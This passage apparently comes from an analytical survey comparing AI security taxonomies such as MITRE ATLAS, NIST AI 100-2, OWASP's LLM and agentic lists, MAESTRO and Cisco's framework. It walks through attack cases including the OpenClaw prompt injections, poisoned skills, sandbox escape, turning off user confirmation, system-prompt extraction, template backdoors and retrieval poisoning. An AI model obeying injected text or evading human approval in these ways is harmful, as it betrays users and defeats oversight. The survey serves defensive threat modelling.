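| Exposed control panels (AML.CS0048) | Hundreds of control panels were open to the internet. A researcher could read credentials for connected services and gain full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran | Initial Access, Credential Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation |
| Poisoned skill (AML.CS0049) | A shared skill containing a hidden prompt could run code on a user's computer | Initial Access, Execution, then possibly Credential Access and Exfiltration |
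| One-click takeover (AML.CS0050) | A link to a malicious page let an attacker change the agent's settings, leave its isolated environment and run commands on the computer itself | Execution, Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation |
| Remote control (AML.CS0051) | Hidden instructions in a web page got the agent to run a script, which planted further instructions in its future prompts | Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Command and Control |

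MITRE writes that the poisoned skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, after researchers exploited flaws in an API to make the skill look trustworthy. MITRE's wording doesn't make clear whether users made those downloads or the researchers inflated the count.

The techniques that recurred were direct and indirect prompt injection, invoking the agent's tools, and changing its configuration. MITRE's announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), says that adversaries rely on "chokepoint techniques", which are presumably these. The idea is that attackers can get in by many routes but have to pass through a few common steps, so defenders should concentrate on those.

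Four incidents are weak evidence for this pattern. Three involve prompt injection, and perhaps two involve a changed configuration. Security researchers carried out all four, so the pattern may reflect what researchers like to test. MITRE treats a technique's maturity as a proxy for how likely it is in the real world, but the levels do not measure how often techniques are used.

Later evidence gives the findings some support, since criminals have used at least two of the methods that the researchers demonstrated. Help Net Security reports that in February VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found malicious OpenClaw skills that were disguised as legitimate automation packages and carried backdoors and programs that steal information. In March Mandiant responded to supply chain attacks associated with a group called TeamPCP, which used prompt injection against AI coding assistants, among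 other methods.

MITRE's claim to have discovered seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" is harder to assess. Its table lists 14 techniques, counting prompt injection and context poisoning once each, but does not mark which are new. Five of the 14 date from September 2025, and prompt injection is older. Escape to Host, in which an attack gets out of the agent's isolated environment, may be one of the seven. MITRE writes that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realised elsewhere, so "unique" cannot mean that they work only against OpenClaw.

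The table also has no row for Command and Control, the last stage of the remote control attack. ATLAS now has a technique for it, AML.T0108. MITRE's *AI Agent* explains that agents suit this use because they can often run commands and reach the internet. The attacker can keep control by changing the agent's configuration or poisoning its context.

### What the mapping added

OpenClaw's users could have learned from a plain account of the four incidents to close off their control panels, distrust shared skills and update their software. That advice was good, and it was enough for most users. The mapping is more useful for seeing how the incidents relate to each other.

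For example, MITRE recommends human approval of an agent's actions to mitigate data collection, exfiltration and data destruction. In the one-click attack, however, an attacker who had changed the agent's configuration could turn off user confirmation. Human approval therefore protects the user only as long as the configuration is safe. The advice and the way around it come from different attacks, so someone who read the incidents separately could easily miss this.

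In the mapping, MITRE gives no mitigation for malicious links, changed configurations or escape to the host, and marks all three as "Still Under Investigation". These are the main steps of the one-click attack, and changing the configuration is also one of the supposed chokepoints. However, the flaw behind the attack is listed in the CVE catalogue, and users can normally fix such flaws by installing a corrected version.

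One entry in the table would be familiar to STRIDE users. MITRE notes that OpenClaw stored web pages, users' commands and the output of skills in the same memory, with no record of how far to trust each one. In a data-flow diagram, this is a missing trust boundary. A draft from OpenClaw's community, *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, combines data-flow diagrams with ATLAS and covers the agent, its gateway, the chat apps and the skill marketplace. The diagrams can show where outside text enters, and ATLAS can help readers work out what an attacker might do with it.

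The mapping gives less help in choosing between defences. MITRE lists guardrails, which are checks on what a model reads and writes, against six of the 14 techniques. The summary of NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* warns that attackers routinely get around guardrails based on prompts, and recommends fixed controls outside the model. NVIDIA's red team had spent six months testing agents and kept finding the same four weaknesses:

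- People who should not have access to the agent can use it.
- The agent's tools can run any code.
- Nothing limits where the agent can send data.
- The agent can read passwords and keys in plain text.

The exposed control panels had at least three of these weaknesses. An engineer building an agent could apply NVIDIA's list directly, but would have to work back from MITRE's techniques to the design faults that allow them. The list also has limits. Mandiant's testers got code out through a site the company had approved, so a rule about destinations would have had to distinguish the company's own GitHub account from a stranger's.

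### Is ATLAS too coarse for attacks through language?

In April 2025, before the agent techniques appeared, Howard (2025) argued in *InjectLab* that ATLAS gave a good high-level view but lacked fine-grained coverage of attacks through language. His examples were identity override, which presumably means making the model act as someone else or as if it were serving someone else, and jailbreak template injection, which would mean reusing a prompt that has worked as a jailbreak before.

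Howard, a student working alone, proposed a matrix of six tactics and 19 techniques for these attacks. Each technique has a test file with a hostile prompt, the reply a safe model should give and an example of an unsafe reply. In one technique, an attacker tries to get a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions by asking it to summarize them. An analyst who sees many such requests in a chatbot's logs can label them and write an alert.

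Later ATLAS additions have not directly met his request. Neither of his examples appears by name in the September 2025 release notes, Zenity's list for early 2026 or the OpenClaw table. MITRE mainly added detail about what agents can access and do. It still groups the different ways of wording an attack under broad entries for prompt injection and jailbreaks. The story that Mandiant's testers told the assistant is close to identity override, but ATLAS would probably classify it as direct prompt injection. The OpenClaw remote control attack used a web page that imitated the agent's control markers, which MITRE classifies as indirect prompt injection.

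This loss of detail matters little to someone choosing defences. Limiting what Mandiant's target could copy, for example, would have worked whatever story the testers told. The detail is more useful to testers, because some kinds of wording may work more often than others, as they did in Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's small chatbot experiment.

In InjectLab, Howard describes a tactic as the attacker's objective, but his first tactic, "Prompt Injection", is a method. Most attacks under his second tactic, "Role Override", would also be prompt injections, so two analysts could easily classify the same attack under different tactics. His testing program only copies a prompt to the clipboard, and the user must paste it into a chatbot and judge the reply. Howard concedes that the work rests more on "structured conjecture" and hands-on practice than on formal research.

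MITRE has since started to provide its own tests. Cunningham and Dotter describe code that simulates prompt injection against companies' chatbots. MITRE plans to release the code and connect it to Caldera, its tool for automating simulated attacks. Tests are probably a better place than the matrix for the detail Howard wanted, because a tester can add a new wording of an attack without waiting for MITRE to define another technique.

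## Taxonomies that sort attacks by attacker goal, weakness or system layer

STRIDE sorts threats by the security property they violate, and ATLAS sorts techniques by the stage of an attack. Other organisations classify much the same attacks differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups them by the attacker's goal. OWASP ranks the weaknesses that attackers exploit. The Berryville Institute and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, work through a system part by part. Cisco covers both attacks and harmful content in one framework.

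### What the attacker wants, controls and knows

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (NIST AI 100-2). They wrote it for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, and hoped it would give later standards a common language. It dates from March 2025, and NIST's publication page lists corrections but no later edition.

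The taxonomy has five axes:

- the type of system, either predictive or generative
- the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, mainly training or deployment
- the attacker's goal
- the attacker's capabilities, such as control of some training data or permission to send queries
- the attacker's knowledge of the system

Attackers of predictive systems have three main goals: to make the system unavailable, to make it give wrong answers (an integrity violation), or to extract information (a privacy compromise). For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's output and includes jailbreaks. This is neater than the STRIDE variants, some of which classify jailbreaks as tampering and others as elevation of privilege.

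The capabilities an attack requires help a team judge whether it is realistic. To use a backdoor in a spam filter, for example, a spammer has to get a trigger phrase into the training messages and later put it in his own email, so a team can stop the attack by blocking either step. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs to the finished model.

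An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from *white-box*, where he knows everything about it, to *black-box*, where he knows almost nothing and can only send queries. A spammer with an ordinary account is a black-box attacker, and one who has read the company's blog about its model is somewhere in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test defences against the strongest possible attacker.

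The term "privacy" can mislead security staff because here it includes model extraction, even if the copied model reveals nothing about any person. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that traditional taxonomies would call this confidentiality, but they follow machine learning researchers' usage.

Each attack has a number, and the index lists 23 different numbers in 36 places because many attacks serve several goals. NIST has since reported an error on the page where the index begins, so the count may change slightly. Prompt injection by a user appears under all four goals in the generative branch. Kiribuchi and colleagues complain that the overlaps make the taxonomy hard for practitioners to use, and point out that model poisoning has three separate numbers. They sort attacks by technical method instead, which avoids most of the repetition. But repetition is hard to avoid in a taxonomy organised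 by goal, and it is more useful to someone who wants to know everything an attacker could gain from one method than to an analyst who has to choose a number for a report.

The entry on indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) shows how the axes work together. The attacker needs *resource control*, the ability to change a document or web page that the model will read. The attacker is a third party, and the victim is often the system's user. To make the system unavailable, the attacker can tell the model to perform a long task before it answers, or to replace letters in retrieved text with lookalikes so that later requests to other software fail. To cause wrong answers, the attacker can have the model suppress or misreport a source. To get information, the attacker can have the model ask the user for it. In one demonstration, researchers got a chatbot to coax a user into revealing his name and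 then pass it on.

Vassilev and colleagues list several defences against prompt injection, including training models to prioritise some instructions over others and removing instructions from outside text. They don't think any of these gives full protection. They suggest that designers assume some injections will succeed and, for example, use several models with different permissions.

The taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary break-ins, such as copying a model file from a badly secured server, to other taxonomies. They also deliberately do not address how an organisation should decide what to build or use in light of these attacks, so a reader with a limited budget has to look elsewhere for priorities.

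### Weaknesses in order of priority

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, first published in 2023, is a prioritized list of weaknesses in applications built on large language models. OWASP (2026) replaced the 2025 edition with a new one on August 3. It is for developers, architects, security teams and the executives responsible for them.

| Weakness, under its 2026 name | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | What goes wrong |
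|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | Confidential data gets out through the application |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | The application depends on a component that nobody should have trusted |
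| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | Someone corrupts the data or the model |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | Nothing limits how much computation a user can trigger |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | A false but credible output influences a decision or an action |
| Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | 8 | Users can extract hidden instructions, tool descriptions or other background text |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | The store that the application searches for relevant text is insecure |
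| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | Other software accepts the model's output without adequate checks |

Sorting by weakness groups attacks that NIST separates. For example, attackers can exploit OWASP's Unbounded Consumption entry to disrupt a service, run up its owner's costs or clone the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. NIST classes model extraction as a privacy compromise and wasting computation as an attack on availability. A developer has less reason to separate them, because one missing limit allows them all. Model theft had its own entry until the 2025 edition dropped it, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes.

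One cleverly written request to a reasoning model can be very expensive, so limiting the number of requests is not enough. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new edition, reports that the entry now recommends limits on tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and on spending. Invicti also mistakenly calls Excessive Agency's three-place rise the biggest on the list, although Unbounded Consumption rose four places.

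Earlier editions based the ranking on practitioners' judgement. In 2026 their vote still counted for three quarters of the ranking, and incident records counted for the rest. ReversingLabs, another security company, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Programs then screened the records and identified 6,639 with enough detail to classify.

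The vote and the incident records differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. This may be because, as OWASP suggests, teams work hard to prevent it and few successful attacks reach a public database. Alternatively, practitioners may overrate the risk, or databases may record many injections under the leak or deletion that followed. The counts are consistent with all three explanations, so Invicti goes too far in concluding that the low numbers mean the defences are working. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues judged that current models were still highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection.

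Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Invicti argues that practitioners still imagine a person reading a wrong answer, when the answer may now trigger an action. Its example is a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. This is a reasonable argument for moving the entry up. However, the entry's position in the incident record depends heavily on which databases OWASP chose, because a database of AI harms probably contains many false answers, while a database of software flaws should contain few.

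In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Invicti explains the division as one between a model that is a component of an application and a model that acts, with tools, a memory and effects on other systems. Giskard (2025), which tests AI systems, names the ten entries:

1. Agent Goal Hijack
2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation
3. Identity and Privilege Abuse
4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities
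5. Unexpected Code Execution
6. Memory and Context Poisoning
7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication
8. Cascading Failures
9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation
10. Rogue Agents

Giskard writes that the team behind the list looked for high-risk issues and evaluated their impact, attack scenarios and remedies. Each entry includes examples, scenarios and prevention advice. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises one entry, *Identity and Privilege Abuse*, as agents reusing, escalating or leaking access they have inherited. For instance, if a manager sets up an agent under her own account and shares it with her department, a junior employee who asks it about salaries could get an answer from files he cannot open himself.

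The list's general remedy is "least agency". According to Aikido, which sells security tools for developers, this means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. It extends the rule of least privilege, which limits what a program may access. For example, an agent that needs access to the payment system to prepare invoices may not need to decide which ones to pay.

Both lists are short, so they are easy to use but leave out a good deal. Kiribuchi and colleagues praise the 2025 LLM list for its clear, practical advice but find that it gives little insight into attackers' capabilities. In *MCPThreatHive*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) consider both lists too abstract for attacks that combine several tools. In their example, a weather service returns text with a malicious payload, and a second tool writes the payload to disk. Each tool works correctly, so a reviewer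 who checks them separately for weaknesses could approve both.

### Components and layers

In the Berryville Institute's 2020 risk analysis, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues divide a generic machine learning system into nine components: raw data in the world, dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm and outputs. They identify 78 risks in these components and in the system as a whole. They want engineers to consider these risks while the design can still be changed.

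They argue that design flaws matter more than lists of attacks. A team that defends against known attacks one at a time may leave the underlying flaw in place for the next attack to exploit. One of their leading risks is manipulation of a system that keeps learning while in use. Anyone who can supply input to such a system can gradually retrain it, as Tay's users did. For the mail filter that learns from user reports, the team would therefore examine how reports feed into training. It could delay the use of new reports, give less weight to reports from new accounts or stop learning from reports altogether, without having to predict who might file false reports or why.

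The approach also finds problems that have no attacker, which a list of attacks would omit, such as a model that has memorised its training data instead of learning a general pattern. But the 78 risks are also a list, and someone had to know about poisoning to recognise the learning loop as dangerous. The institute's work probably helps people consider risks earlier without removing the need to know about attacks. The institute published a second analysis, on large language models, in 2024.

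MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's framework for AI agents, has seven layers:

1. Foundation models
2. Data operations
3. Agent frameworks, the software used to build agents
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability
6. Security and compliance
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other agents

A security engineer or developer assigns the parts of a system to these layers, looks for threats in each and then considers attacks that cross between layers. The data operations layer, for example, includes databases and the pipelines that retrieve documents for a model. Attackers can poison or steal the data in this layer or compromise a retrieval pipeline.

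Layers make it easy to divide up work, because different teams often run the database, the agent software and the servers. They suit the weather example less well, because the danger there comes from the way two tools combine. MAESTRO's last step covers such combinations in principle, but the analyst still has to think of them. Shen and colleagues find the layers useful for breaking down an architecture, but note that MAESTRO works at the level of system design and does not detect threats automatically. The security and compliance layer also overlaps with the other six, so two analysts could easily put a disabled audit log in different layers.

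### Cisco's combination of security and safety

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines AI security as protecting AI systems from unauthorised use and from attacks on their availability and integrity, while keeping them accountable. It defines AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. Chang, Saade and colleagues want developers, security staff, business managers and compliance officers to use one vocabulary for both.

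The security part has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, and the safety part has 25 categories of harmful content. The security part is structured much like ATLAS. For instance, Direct Prompt Injection (AITech-1.1) is one of four techniques under the objective Goal Hijacking (OB-001). In a direct prompt injection, the attacker writes a prompt that overrides the system's instructions or safety constraints and steers the model towards their own aim.

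Cisco's taxonomy places each technique under a single objective, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that techniques often serve several. NIST instead lists an attack under every goal it serves. Cisco's approach avoids double counting, but a reader worried about data theft who looks only under that heading may not find prompt injection.

Combining security and safety makes sense when one incident involves both. Chang and colleagues describe an attacker who uses prompt injection to get past content filters and extract private training data. In many companies, one team would record the harmful text and another the stolen data, and they might not notice that the same prompt caused both. With a shared framework, the teams can combine the two records and test for both problems together.

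The combination also obscures whether there was an attacker. Suppose a customer service chatbot insults someone. If a user tricked it into doing so, the company can block that user's account and look for similar prompts. If the customer had asked an ordinary question, the company has to change the model or its instructions instead. A responder who sees only "harassment" in the record cannot tell which case she has. Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy separated intentional from unintentional failures for similar reasons.

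Security staff usually protect users and their data from outsiders, but in content safety the user may be the threat, for example if he asks how to make a weapon. People are also more likely to disagree about whether an answer was fair than about whether someone stole a document. Chang and colleagues limit the confusion by listing attacks and harmful content separately, which makes their framework less integrated than its name suggests but probably easier to use.

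### False bank details in the document store

Suppose a company's accounts department uses an AI assistant that searches internal documents before it answers. An outsider forges a letter from a real supplier, giving his own bank details as the supplier's new ones, and uploads it through the supplier portal. When a clerk asks where to send a payment, the assistant answers from the forged letter, and the clerk pays the attacker.

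All these taxonomies have a place for poisoned retrieval data, but they lead the reader to different actions.

| Taxonomy | Where the letter belongs | What the reader would do |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Knowledge base poisoning, under indirect prompt injection | Find out who can change what the model reads, and separate outside text from instructions |
| OWASP's LLM list | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, or Data and Model Poisoning | Restrict access to the document store and validate its sources |
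| OWASP's agentic list | Memory and Context Poisoning | Look for the false details in other sessions and agents, and limit what an agent may do with them |
| Berryville Institute | Trustworthiness of raw data | Reconsider a design in which outsiders' letters count as company knowledge |
| MAESTRO | Data operations layer | Have the team that runs the retrieval pipeline secure it, then trace the effects in other layers |
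| Cisco's framework | Data security | Protect the integrity of retrieved documents and of the database that holds them |

NIST's classification is the least helpful here because it puts retrieval poisoning under prompt injection. Most defences against prompt injection look for instructions in outside text, but the letter contains a false fact and no instructions. Kiribuchi and colleagues classify retrieval poisoning the same way, so their readers could also make the mistake of relying on these defences. Looking for a flood of suspicious uploads would not work either, since Vassilev and colleagues mention research in which a single poisoned document caused several kinds of harm.

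OWASP's LLM list gets closer. Cobalt's *Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends access controls and validation of data and sources. Access controls would not stop the outsider, because the portal exists to accept letters from suppliers. Validation would work if someone called the supplier on a known number before the letter entered the store, as companies already do to prevent paper invoice fraud.

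The entry on Memory and Context Poisoning is more useful after the attack. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes such poisoning as planting false knowledge that can affect behaviour across sessions or agents. A responder who reads this will check the agent's memory and other agents as well as the letter, since the agent may have saved the bank details or passed them on.

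A team could also classify the assistant's wrong answer to the clerk as Misinformation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's advice for that entry includes basing outputs on authoritative, current sources. The assistant appeared to follow this advice, because the forged letter was the most recent document about the supplier's bank account.

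## Which attacks each taxonomy covers

All the taxonomies in the previous section had a place for the forged supplier letter, but some of them led the reader to a defence that would not have stopped it. People who claim that a taxonomy covers an attack can mean three different things:

- The attack fits one of the taxonomy's categories.
- The attack has an entry of its own, with a name and a description.
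- That entry also gives evidence that the attack works and suggests countermeasures.

In *property inference*, an attacker learns a general fact about the training data but nothing about any single record. For example, a competitor might send thousands of messages to a mail filter's API, work out from the scores that about a third of the training messages were in Portuguese, and conclude that the company has signed a large customer in Brazil. In STRIDE, this attack falls under information disclosure. NIST gives it its own number, while ATLAS mentions it only in half a sentence in the entry on membership inference.

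STRIDE's six categories are so broad that nearly every attack fits at least one, but they include no entries for particular attacks on machine learning. ATLAS does have such entries, usually with a description and a level of evidence, and often with mitigations, but an attack that MITRE has not added may not fit anywhere in it. Mitigations are sometimes missing even when there is evidence for an attack. In February 2026, for example, MITRE had evidence that attackers could change the configuration of the agent OpenClaw, but offered no mitigation.

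A threat's category alone may not help much in choosing a defence. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) applies STRIDE to five components of systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for linking agents to outside tools. It classifies "AI Model Vulnerabilities", in which faulty outputs or exploited weaknesses disrupt the system, as denial of service. That category fits a model that stops answering. But if the faulty output is a payment to the wrong account, the service is running normally, and denial-of-service defences such as extra capacity or request limits won't help.

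### Ten attacks in five taxonomies

The table matches ten attacks with STRIDE, the eleven threats Microsoft listed in 2019, the July 2026 release of ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's two lists. A dagger (†) marks a published match. The other matches are judgements based on the entries' wording. The ATLAS column also gives MITRE's maturity level, which shows whether the evidence comes from research (feasible), a realistic test (demonstrated) or a real attack (realized).

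| Attack | STRIDE | Microsoft 2019 | ATLAS (AML.) | NIST (NISTAML.) | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Tampering†, a poor fit | 1 and 7 | T0015†, realized | 022†, 025† | None |
| Training data poisoning | Tampering† | 2 | T0020†, realized | 013† and four others† | Data and Model Poisoning |
| Model extraction | Information disclosure† | 5 | T0024.002†, realized | 031† | Unbounded Consumption† |
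| Membership inference | Information disclosure | 4 | T0024.000†, feasible | 033† | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Property inference | Information disclosure | None | A phrase in T0024.000 | 034† | Sensitive Information Disclosure, at a stretch |
| Backdoored model | Tampering† | 9 and 10 | T0018.000†, demonstrated | 011†, 026†, 051† | Supply Chain |
| Energy-wasting inputs | Denial of service† | None | T0034.001, feasible | 014† | Unbounded Consumption |
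| Indirect prompt injection | Tampering† or elevation of privilege | None | T0051.001, demonstrated | 015† | Prompt Injection† |
| Memory poisoning | Tampering | None | T0080.000, demonstrated | 015 comes closest | Memory and Context Poisoning |
| Hardware bit flips | Tampering | None | No specific match | 031†, for theft only | None |

The published matches for ATLAS and NIST come from Kiribuchi and colleagues. Those for STRIDE come from Microsoft's 2019 guide and two of the STRIDE variants, one by Moia and colleagues and the other by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz. OWASP itself connects model cloning with Unbounded Consumption, and the match for prompt injection comes from a taxonomy of threats to MCP.

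STRIDE has a category for every attack in the table, though the one for evasion fits poorly. Microsoft's 2019 list has entries for five of the ten attacks. Given its age, it is unsurprising that it omits prompt injection and memory poisoning, and Microsoft's 2026 advice deals with untrusted text in a model's input. ATLAS and NIST each have entries for eight attacks, but only NIST includes property inference and only ATLAS includes memory poisoning.

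These totals depend on the choice of attacks. NIST would have a higher total than ATLAS if the table included ten ways to extract facts about training data, while ATLAS would have a much higher total if it included ten ways to misuse an agent's tools. OWASP's lists don't cover evasion because OWASP wrote them for language models and agents. That gap matters to a company with a spam filter but not to one that runs only a chatbot.

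The attacks that a name covers can also change. People usually think of a backdoored model as one whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) an attacker has altered. On July 31, 2026, MITRE added an entry for a version that leaves the weights unchanged. Some model files also contain the template that assembles the text the model reads, and in this version the attacker edits the template to add hidden instructions. A team that only checked whether the weights were genuine would miss this attack, even if its records listed backdoored models as covered.

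The maturity levels also need to be read with care. MITRE rates deepfake-assisted phishing as only feasible, although the entry describes extensive criminal campaigns and cites ten cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. By MITRE's definitions, the technique should be rated realized. MITRE created the entry only in April 2026, so the rating may be a mistake that MITRE will correct, but a team that filtered the matrix for realized techniques would miss this one.

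### Five gaps that a Japanese guide found

In a comparison published in June 2025, Kiribuchi and colleagues matched the attacks in their guide with the entries in NIST's taxonomy and in ATLAS. They reported that five of the attacks were missing from ATLAS: attribute inference, property inference, prompt stealing, adversarial fine-tuning and Rowhammer.

In attribute inference, the attacker already knows part of someone's record and uses the model to guess the rest, such as a diagnosis. Prompt stealing presumably means working out a prompt from the model's output, since the guide treats tricking a model into revealing its instructions as prompt injection. Adversarial fine-tuning is further training that makes a model misbehave, for example by removing its refusals. Rowhammer is an attack on memory chips in which the attacker reads one row repeatedly until electrical interference flips bits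 in the rows next to it.

The table compares these claims with the July 2026 release of ATLAS.

| Claimed gap | What ATLAS contains | Does the gap remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | The entry on model inversion mentions reconstructing sensitive features | Partly |
| Property inference | The entry on membership inference mentions "global characteristics" of the training data | Partly: no entry of its own |
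| Prompt stealing | The entry on system prompts covers prompt injection and reading configuration files | Yes, for prompts that an attacker infers from outputs |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | The entry on jailbreaks describes fine-tuning a model to reduce refusals | No, though it has no entry of its own |
| Rowhammer | One entry covers hardware suppliers and another covers direct changes to a model's weights | Apparently: neither entry mentions flipping bits |

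Three of the five gaps are therefore partly or wholly closed, if a passage in another entry counts as coverage. Kiribuchi and colleagues may still have been right in 2025, because they may have looked for separate entries, and MITRE has since revised the text of nearly every technique. An analyst can learn from the phrase about global characteristics that property inference exists, but she can't tag an alert as property inference, because the only identifier available is for membership inference.

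The guide lists fewer gaps in NIST's taxonomy, which lacked code injection and adversarial fine-tuning. NIST leaves ordinary software attacks to other taxonomies, so it probably left out code injection on purpose. The guide matches Rowhammer with NIST's entry on model extraction, which makes sense if the attacker uses flipped bits to learn a model's weights. That entry does not cover an attacker who flips bits to make the model give wrong answers.

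Some of the guide's matches with ATLAS are out of date. The guide cites AML.T0019 and AML.T0058 for publishing poisoned datasets and models, but MITRE has since moved both under AML.T0115. It matches code injection with AML.T0018.001, which now covers changing a model's architecture, while malicious code in model files has a different number. Because identifiers can change, anyone who publishes a crosswalk should state the ATLAS version it uses.

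### Cisco's scorecard

Chang and colleagues compared Cisco's framework with ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's work and a group of industry guidelines. They rated each "Yes", "Partial" or "No" on seven qualities, such as supply chain and content safety. Cisco's framework got a "Yes" on all seven, while the other four got a total of three "Yes" ratings out of 28.

The qualities rated in the table favour Cisco's framework. Most of them repeat its design principles, and one, "unified integration", is close to a description of it. A table that rated frameworks by their links to documented attacks would probably have put ATLAS first.

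At least two of the ratings for ATLAS are also hard to defend. Cisco's December 2025 report gave ATLAS a "No" for attacks involving several agents or tools. But MITRE had released a batch of agent techniques that September, and its release notes show that it renamed an existing technique, "LLM Plugin Compromise", to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". "Partial" would have been fair, because ATLAS covered tool invocation but few of the September entries concern agents that work together.

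The "No" for attacks through several kinds of media is even odder, because ATLAS covers printed patterns that fool cameras. MITRE's entry on disguising prompts, created in March 2025, also includes instructions hidden in an image's pixels or an audio file's metadata. Cisco was right that ATLAS has little on harmful content as such, but MITRE did not set out to classify such content.

### Thirty-eight threats to MCP

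In *MCP-38* (2026), Shen and colleagues list 38 threats to systems that use MCP. In a later paper on software that applies the list, they report that all 38 map to a primary STRIDE category, but they also argue that STRIDE and ATLAS don't natively capture attacks on a model's reasoning.

The two claims are compatible because an attack can easily fit a category. An agent chooses between tools by reading a description of each in ordinary language. In *preference manipulation*, a supplier words his tool's description so that the agent picks it over a trusted alternative. He alters no code and, like the spammer who rewords his own message, edits only text he has every right to edit. An analyst can fit this attack into a STRIDE category, but the category probably wouldn't have made her think of the attack.

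*MCP-38* assigned STRIDE letters to threats that already had names and descriptions. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* also took threats from earlier work and then sorted them. Both studies show that these threats can be classified under STRIDE once they are known, but neither tested whether a team with only STRIDE and a diagram would find them.

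The criticism of ATLAS is less convincing. Shen and colleagues write that it models threats as concrete actions on a system, such as opening files or network connections. But since October 2023 MITRE has had an entry for prompt injection, which works by influencing what a model does with text. The current release also covers tools with malicious descriptions and has an entry for *rug pulls*, in which a supplier waits until enough people trust a product and then replaces it with a malicious version. MCP makes rug pulls easier because it does not require suppliers to sign their tool descriptions or fix them to a version. Preference manipulation is a better example of a gap. The entry on malicious tools mentions changes to how an agent uses other tools, but not a supplier who writes a more persuasive description.

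*MCP-38* also compares its list with OWASP's, and reports that each of the ten entries in the 2025 list for language models, and each of the ten for agents, matches at least one MCP threat. This test is easy to pass because a single match is enough. For example, the paper matches Data and Model Poisoning to three threats, including indirect prompt injection, which need not alter the training data or the model. A list of MCP threats would not include poisoning a spam filter through user reports, but the entry still counts as covered.

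*MCP-38* identifies three threats with no OWASP counterpart: preference manipulation, rug pulls and DNS rebinding, in which a malicious web page gets a visitor's browser to contact services on the visitor's own machine. It also separates direct from indirect prompt injection, because defenders need different methods to detect them. A developer who connects an agent to outside tools could check for all of these.

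In the software Shen and colleagues describe, a language model reads reports of new threats and assigns each a STRIDE category and an MCP-38 number. A fixed table then converts the number into OWASP categories. As they claim, the table prevents invented OWASP labels, but it will still return the wrong OWASP category if the model picks the wrong MCP-38 number.

### What 133 recorded incidents suggest

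A crosswalk shows whether a taxonomy covers an attack, but not whether the attack harms anyone in practice. Huwyler (2025) looked for evidence of harm in the AI Incident Database. His taxonomy, presented in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, has nine domains and 53 threats, and links each domain to kinds of business loss so that companies can estimate what an incident would cost. He used it to classify 133 incidents reported between May 30 and November 17, 2025.

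| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| The other six domains together | 9 | 7% |

The other six domains, which include poisoning, evasion and similar attacks, privacy, and theft of intellectual property, account for nine incidents in total. Most of the attacks in the crosswalk above fall in these domains. Huwyler concludes that academics concentrate on novel attacks, while misuse and unreliable outputs dominate in practice.

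He may well be right, but his evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. "Misuse" includes prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attacks on an AI system, as well as deepfakes and disinformation, in which someone uses a working system to harm other people. He does not break down the 81 incidents, so they could nearly all be deepfakes. A company that wants to protect its chatbot can't tell from the figure how often people attack chatbots.

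Huwyler also devised the categories and classified the incidents himself, and reports no check by a second person. His methods section gives the same number of incidents as his results, but a different period (2019 to 2025) and different most common failures (unreliable outputs and biases). The abstract, like the results, dates the incidents to 2025, so the results are probably correct. He treats the fact that all 133 incidents fitted his taxonomy as validation, but few incidents would probably fall outside domains as broad as "misuse" and "unreliable outputs".

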